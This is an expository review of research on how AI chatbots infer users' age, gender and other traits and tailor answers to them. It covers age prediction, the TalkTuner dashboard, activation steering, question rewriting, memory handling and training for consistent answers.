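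Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets some absolute limits, but the company mostly wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out suitable rules for itself. This suits user modelling, because no list could cover how a model should interpret every possible cue about a user. But an outsider who finds Claude adapting to a guess can't easily look up whether Anthropic intended it.

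Anthropic's published instructions tell Claude that when it limits an answer to protect a child, it should state the principle but not reveal "which cues tripped". This applies to Claude's written reasoning as well as its reply. Anthropic says that describing the boundary teaches people how to rephrase a request to get around it.

Claude has good reason not to reveal which cue changed its answer when the user is an adult looking for a way to harm children. But an adult whom Claude has misjudged doesn't find out which cue caused the mistake either. Full transparency would help both of them, so a test based on what an informed user would endorse can't require Claude to inform every user when it answers.

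### Guessing a user's age

ChatGPT's age prediction, which estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, is unusual because OpenAI has announced it. The Model Spec allows some of OpenAI's rules to vary with user characteristics such as age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults.

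The main argument for predicting age is that the alternatives are weak. A teenager can type in a false date of birth, and a model that uses only the current conversation may have no evidence of the user's age. Common Sense Media (2026), an organization that reviews media and technology for families, reports that Claude, which is built for adults, sometimes checks a user's age. It found that the checks were inconsistent and that users could avoid them by starting a new chat. An age estimate attached to the account would still apply in a new chat.

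Age is also a better reason to change an answer than gender is to change a salary. Most people accept that a 14-year-old should be treated differently from a 40-year-old on some subjects, and parents would probably support a system that did this.

The first objection is that the system will misclassify some users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the system correctly classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults. It would flag 90 minors and miss 10. It would also flag 90 of the 900 adults, so half of the people it restricted would be adults. OpenAI could flag fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence that a user is a minor, but the system would then miss more minors.

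An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor may have to prove their age to correct the error, which usually means giving the company more personal information. The system also has to examine everyone's activity to find the minority who are under 18. And an age estimate collected for safety could be useful for other purposes, such as advertising, which made participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study uncomfortable.

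Letting users correct what a system assumes about them can also conflict with protecting them. For example, a teenager could delete the detail that gave away their age. Common Sense Media's assessment describes the background profile that Claude keeps of each user, which the user can edit or delete. It calls this transparency a genuine privacy feature, but also lists users' ability to edit the profile among the weaknesses in Claude's safeguards.

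Many 16-year-olds would not endorse age prediction however well informed they were, because it is meant to keep them from something they want. Choi and colleagues offer endorsement as a sign that an adaptation is probably fine, but that doesn't mean every adaptation without it is wrong. When users wouldn't endorse a guess meant to protect them, it needs some other justification, such as evidence that the restrictions prevent harm and that few adults lose access to things they need.

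User complaints would be a poor source of that evidence. Adults have a reason to complain when ChatGPT treats them as children, but teenagers have good reason to keep quiet about being treated as adults.

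## What reduces unwanted adaptation?

Users can correct a wrong guess only if they know about it, so one remedy is to show them the model's guesses about them. Other remedies change the model's activations, the text it receives, or the way developers train it.

### Showing users the guess

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented TalkTuner, the first working dashboard of this kind. It sits beside a chat with Llama 2 Chat 13B, a long superseded model, and shows the model's apparent guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each attribute starts as "unknown", then shows a guess with the model's confidence as a percentage, which changes as the conversation goes on.

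Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew to train the probes behind the display. Suitable data from real people was hard to find, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write 13,900 conversations while playing users with a given attribute. GPT-4's guesses from the text matched the intended attribute in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not judge education unless the user stated it. The researchers dropped non-binary users because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

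Neplenbroek and colleagues point out that a language model playing a woman or a teenager conveys gender or age mostly through stereotypes. The probes may therefore have learned to recognize stereotypical topics in addition to whatever the model infers about its user.

TalkTuner uses one set of probes to read the model's guesses about its user and another to change them. Chen and colleagues trained the reading probes on activations at the end of an added, unfinished sentence, "I think the gender of this user is". They trained the control probes on activations at the end of the user's own message, just before the model answers the request. The reading probes were slightly more accurate on new conversations (94% to 98%, against 91% to 96%), but the control probes were better at steering. When the researchers steered answers towards opposite groups, GPT-4 matched the answers to the correct groups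 in 93% to 100% of cases with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes.

A user who disagrees with one of the model's guesses about them can set it to 100% or 0% with an arrow button. TalkTuner then steers the model to match and regenerates the answer. This can change the facts in the answer as well as its tone. The model's first answer to a question about travel to Hawaii included both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered the model to treat the user as having low socioeconomic status, its answer falsely stated that there were no direct flights. Steering may affect the model more strongly than an ordinary conversation would, so this example doesn't show that poorer users usually got the false answer.

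Chen and colleagues tested the dashboard with 19 people, most of them students or researchers under 35. Participants asked for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using an ordinary chat for one task, a dashboard without controls for another, and a dashboard with controls for the third. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education matched what participants had reported 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

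Five participants felt uncomfortable seeing the guesses, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, participants on average rated their desire to see the user model at 6.1 out of 7 and their desire to control it at 6.0. One said that if the model was going to make such guesses anyway, they would rather see and adjust them.

The controls also helped people find bias. Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers, often by changing an attribute to see what somebody else would get. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day itinerary. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman was sad to find that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

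These discoveries made some participants trust the chatbot less, while ten associated trust with an accurate user model. The second reaction may be a drawback of the dashboard, because a model that guesses someone's age correctly can still give them bad travel advice. The study measured what participants noticed and felt, but did not test whether they got better answers.

Later displays for ordinary users have mostly shown the chatbot's own traits. *Neural Transparency* (2025) predicts these from the chatbot's activations before people use it. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, added a live version for Llama 3.1 8B, covering traits such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. In a randomized study with 246 people, seeing a display improved participants' judgements of the chatbot's behavior by about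 a third of a standard deviation and reduced their overconfidence. The live version worked better than a fixed one. This is stronger evidence than the TalkTuner study that ordinary people can learn from a display of activations, but the display did not show what the model assumed about them.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 tools for examining or changing a model's internal state. Only three are for ordinary users, and TalkTuner is the only one that shows information about the user. The paper also proposes a more ambitious tool called *Latent Mirror*. In its example, a user wonders why an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walks. Latent Mirror would trace the suggestions to the model's guess that the user has a chronic illness, show the one old message that prompted it, and let the user suppress the guess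 and compare the answers.

Latent Mirror is only a proposal, and it would need much more reliable tools for describing activations than exist now. Huang and colleagues also warn that a company could use such a detailed picture of a user to target advertising.

### Changing the model's activations

A developer could also remove a cue's influence without involving the user. Yan and colleagues did this for film recommendations and compared it with telling the model to ignore demographics.

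The instruction had little effect. In Qwen3 8B, it moved the films' plots away from those expected for the cued group by 0.006 to 0.052, while pushing against the cue's direction at the highest strength moved them by 0.055 to 0.306. In Mistral 7B, the instruction moved the plots towards those expected for the cued group for one attribute in each of the three pairs that Yan and colleagues tested. They describe this as increased stereotyping, but the shifts were only 0.005 to 0.013, small enough that they may be due to chance.

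The comparison also makes the stronger intervention look more effective than it is, because any disturbance to the model can change the plots. When the researchers instead counted films associated with the targeted group, the intervention reduced them significantly in only seven of 18 cases.

Removing one attribute can disturb another because their directions may overlap. Suppose v is the direction for race and a is the direction for age. After the intervention, the part of the activations along a is

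h′ · a = h · a − α(v · h)(v · a).

If the race and age directions are at right angles, v · a is zero and the age reading stays the same. If v · a is 0.3 and v · h is 2, removing race exactly (α = 1) also lowers the age reading by 0.6, and setting α to 5 lowers it by 3.

Yan and colleagues removed this overlap before they intervened, yet in Qwen3 8B, films associated with age still declined along with those associated with race. One likely reason is that they used an average direction, which may fit individual conversations poorly. When they tried to reconstruct the effect of two cues in one conversation from their separate effects in another, the fit fell from 0.65 to about 0.10. Even if the average directions for race and age are at right angles, the two may overlap in a particular user's conversation. Later layers can also combine information that was separate when the researchers intervened.

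Neplenbroek and colleagues used a probe to steer models back towards a user's stated identity when stereotypical interests had obscured it. After steering, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B ranked the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When the steering was too strong, the answer degenerated into the name of the group.

The method worked much less well when users hadn't stated their demographic group. In those cases, steering towards "no information" made answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often. The probe had learned "no information" from introductions such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions", so it may have learned to detect introductions without demographics rather than the model having no opinion about the user. This seriously limits the method's use for implicit personalization,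 because most users don't state the trait that the model is guessing.

### Changing what the model reads

Another way to keep a trait from affecting an answer is to delete any mention of it from the question. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds statements of identity in a question and asks a language model whether each one matters for the answer. The system removes those that don't and answers the rewritten question. For example, it removes "I am a high school student" from a question about Jewish tradition but keeps "Jewish".

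They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 8B with 18 stated identities. For each test, they measured how far the scores strayed from their average:

bias = (1/18) Σᵢ |sᵢ − s|,

where sᵢ is the score for identity i and s is the average. Rewriting reduced this by 57% to 89%, depending on the test. Most of the original differences were small, though. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA varied by 0.9 percentage points on this measure before rewriting and 0.15 afterwards.

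Some reduction was almost guaranteed, because removing the identity turns 18 different prompts into nearly the same one. Accuracy stayed about the same as for questions that never mentioned an identity, which is a more useful result. The rewriting matched human judgement in 98.8% of 500 cases, but it sometimes removed something relevant, such as "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

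Telling the model not to use the user's identity was less reliable than rewriting. It reduced bias on three of the tests but increased it by 32% on the fourth, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. But on the real message that opened with "I was born in 1985", the instruction worked slightly better than rewriting.

Rewriting needs no access to activations, so it could work with a closed model. But Zhang and colleagues tested only stated identities and left inferred ones to future research. Their system would not remove cues such as a dialect, a hobby or a stereotypical topic.

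A model can avoid guessing by asking a clarifying question. For example, it can ask which country's law applies without asking about the user's nationality. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks users to choose their location and then requests any missing facts before it answers. This shows that the approach is practical, but not how much unwanted adaptation it prevents. General-purpose models may need training to do this, since *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they recognize ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. An extra question is worthwhile for legal advice but would be annoying before every film recommendation.

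Users who suspect a wrong guess can state the trait themselves. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that this weakened stereotypes but did not always override them. The effect can also fade. In conversations with no stereotypical content, the probes still recovered a stated attribute from Llama more than 90% of the time after six further messages, but for OLMo, accuracy on age had dropped to 67%. Repeating the information might help, but the researchers did not test that.

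Stating a trait also carries a risk. Weeber and colleagues found that explicit labels changed answers more often than names or chat histories did. A man who keeps getting dress recommendations has good reason to say he is a man, but an applicant asking what salary to request may do better not to mention gender.

### Editing memory and starting again

Deleting a false memory stops the product from supplying it again, but the model can still make the same guess from a new message. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish in this way between what a platform stores and what a model can infer. Researchers have compared answers with and without a memory profile, which is close to testing what happens when users switch memory off. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, models agreed inappropriately 7 points less often without the matching profile. There is less evidence about the effect of editing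 a single entry.

Models are poor at ignoring irrelevant memories. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that people ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, compared with 6% to 38% for models. In one example, a user asked for a gift for a cat, and stored preferences for lively reunions pushed the model towards a party. More capable models did worse in one version of the test, so this problem may not disappear as models improve. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems supply information even when it is irrelevant to the question, and that models then pay more attention to it than to the question.

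Developers could organize memories better instead of deleting them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grouped memories by area of life, such as health or work, before giving them to the model. Across seven models, the best format reduced the influence of memories from unrelated areas by 8.8% on average without making the answers less useful. The gain is modest, but the method requires no retraining. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead trained a reward model on users' own judgements of when and how a memory should shape an answer.

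Starting a new chat removes cues from earlier messages. One participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) did this when a model kept changing their code to fit an old requirement. This could plausibly work because earlier chats can strongly affect later advice, but the participant's experience is only an anecdote. However, memory and custom instructions stay in place unless the user turns them off, and the user will probably write in the same style as before.

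### Training for consistent answers

The remedies above leave the model unchanged. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues instead tried to train a model to treat users consistently.

The researchers collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. For example, "I'm a white person. How do I achieve a long term savings goal?" should get the same advice as the version from a Black person. They first trained Qwen3 4B Base on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people. Then they applied reinforcement learning, in which a *reward model*, trained to predict human preferences, scored 16 answers to each prompt.

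Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but widened the differences between groups, partly because the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a White person or a man. Ordinary training also compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it does not discourage the model from answering a man and a woman differently.

The most successful remedy adds a penalty for such differences. Let x be the woman's prompt and y the answers to it, and let x′ and y′ be the same for the man. The function τ swaps words such as "he" and "she", and r is the reward model's score. Training then tries to reduce

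½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

where E is the average over answers. The first half asks whether the man's answers, reworded for a woman, would have scored as well with her prompt as her own answers did. If hers average 5 and his average 4, that half of the penalty is 0.5. Because both sets of answers get their scores with the same prompt, a reward model that simply favors one prompt over the other cannot create a gap.

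This method kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness and gave the most consistent open-ended answers. But all four methods Demir and colleagues tried only slowed the growth of the differences.

The results also matter for audits before release, because multiple-choice tests can miss differences in longer answers. One of the other methods trained the model to predict the same next word for both prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests, but the model's longer answers still diverged. When asked about the role of a female change-management executive, the model described a champion of gender inclusion with strong empathy. It gave the male version a more ordinary job description. On BBQ, a common multiple-choice test of bias, even the model with ordinary training looked less biased than before, although its open-ended answers had become less consistent.

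An audit should include the kinds of answers that users read. OpenAI's evaluation of names does this, but an audit should also vary dialect and topic, and look for harm to small groups of users. Standard tests mostly missed such harm in Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot. An audit reduces unwanted adaptation only if the developer acts on the result.

Demir and colleagues' experiment is a limited test of implicit personalization. The prompts named the race or gender, so the model did not have to infer it, and some prompts were about people other than the user. The model was also small, and the AI judges that rated its answers showed only fair agreement beyond chance.

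### Keeping the help that users want

The remedies differ in who can use them and in what they might take away.

| Remedy | What it needs | Evidence for inferred traits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard with controls | Access to activations and labelled conversations | Helped 19 people notice and change guesses | Users have to check it, and some find it uncomfortable |
| Removing a cue's direction | Access to activations and matched conversations | Worked in some models and for some attributes | Can affect other attributes |
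| Telling the model to ignore demographics | One instruction | Little effect on film recommendations | Sometimes backfires |
| Rewriting the question | A second processing step | Tested only on stated traits | May delete relevant details |
| Clarifying question | A model that asks when it should | Plausible | Takes the user's time |
| Switching off memory or starting a new chat | A few clicks | Mostly indirect | Loses useful context |
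| Training for consistency | Paired prompts and retraining | Tested mainly on stated traits | Can weaken appropriate adaptation |

A model that ignored everything about its users would avoid many of these problems, but it would also be less useful. The man in the TalkTuner study who got dress recommendations wanted the model to stop taking him for a woman, not to forget about gender. Yan and colleagues warn that removing the age direction could remove suitable film recommendations for a child along with the stereotypes, and they regard their method as a diagnostic tool that isn't ready for products. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) likewise found that privacy defenses that reduce what an agent's behavior reveals about its user can also remove useful personalization.

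One way to limit the loss is to apply a remedy only where the trait should not matter. Demir and colleagues added their penalty only to the pairs that deserved the same answer. The model still adapted well in open-ended answers where race or gender was relevant, but it did worse than a model with ordinary training on multiple-choice questions that required different treatment. On one test of yes-or-no decisions, the gap between groups grew as much as it had without the penalty. Someone also has to label which differences are relevant, and the researchers acknowledge that people can dispute those labels.

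Zhang and colleagues instead separate content from style. Their system can first write an answer without the user's identity, then adjust the wording for a high school student or someone with a PhD. If the new version changes the meaning, the system returns the original answer. This method changed the reading level substantially while keeping differences in accuracy small, whereas telling the model to adapt its style increased those differences on two of three tests. The same check might catch details missing from health answers for people who seem less literate, but the researchers did not test it on medical advice.
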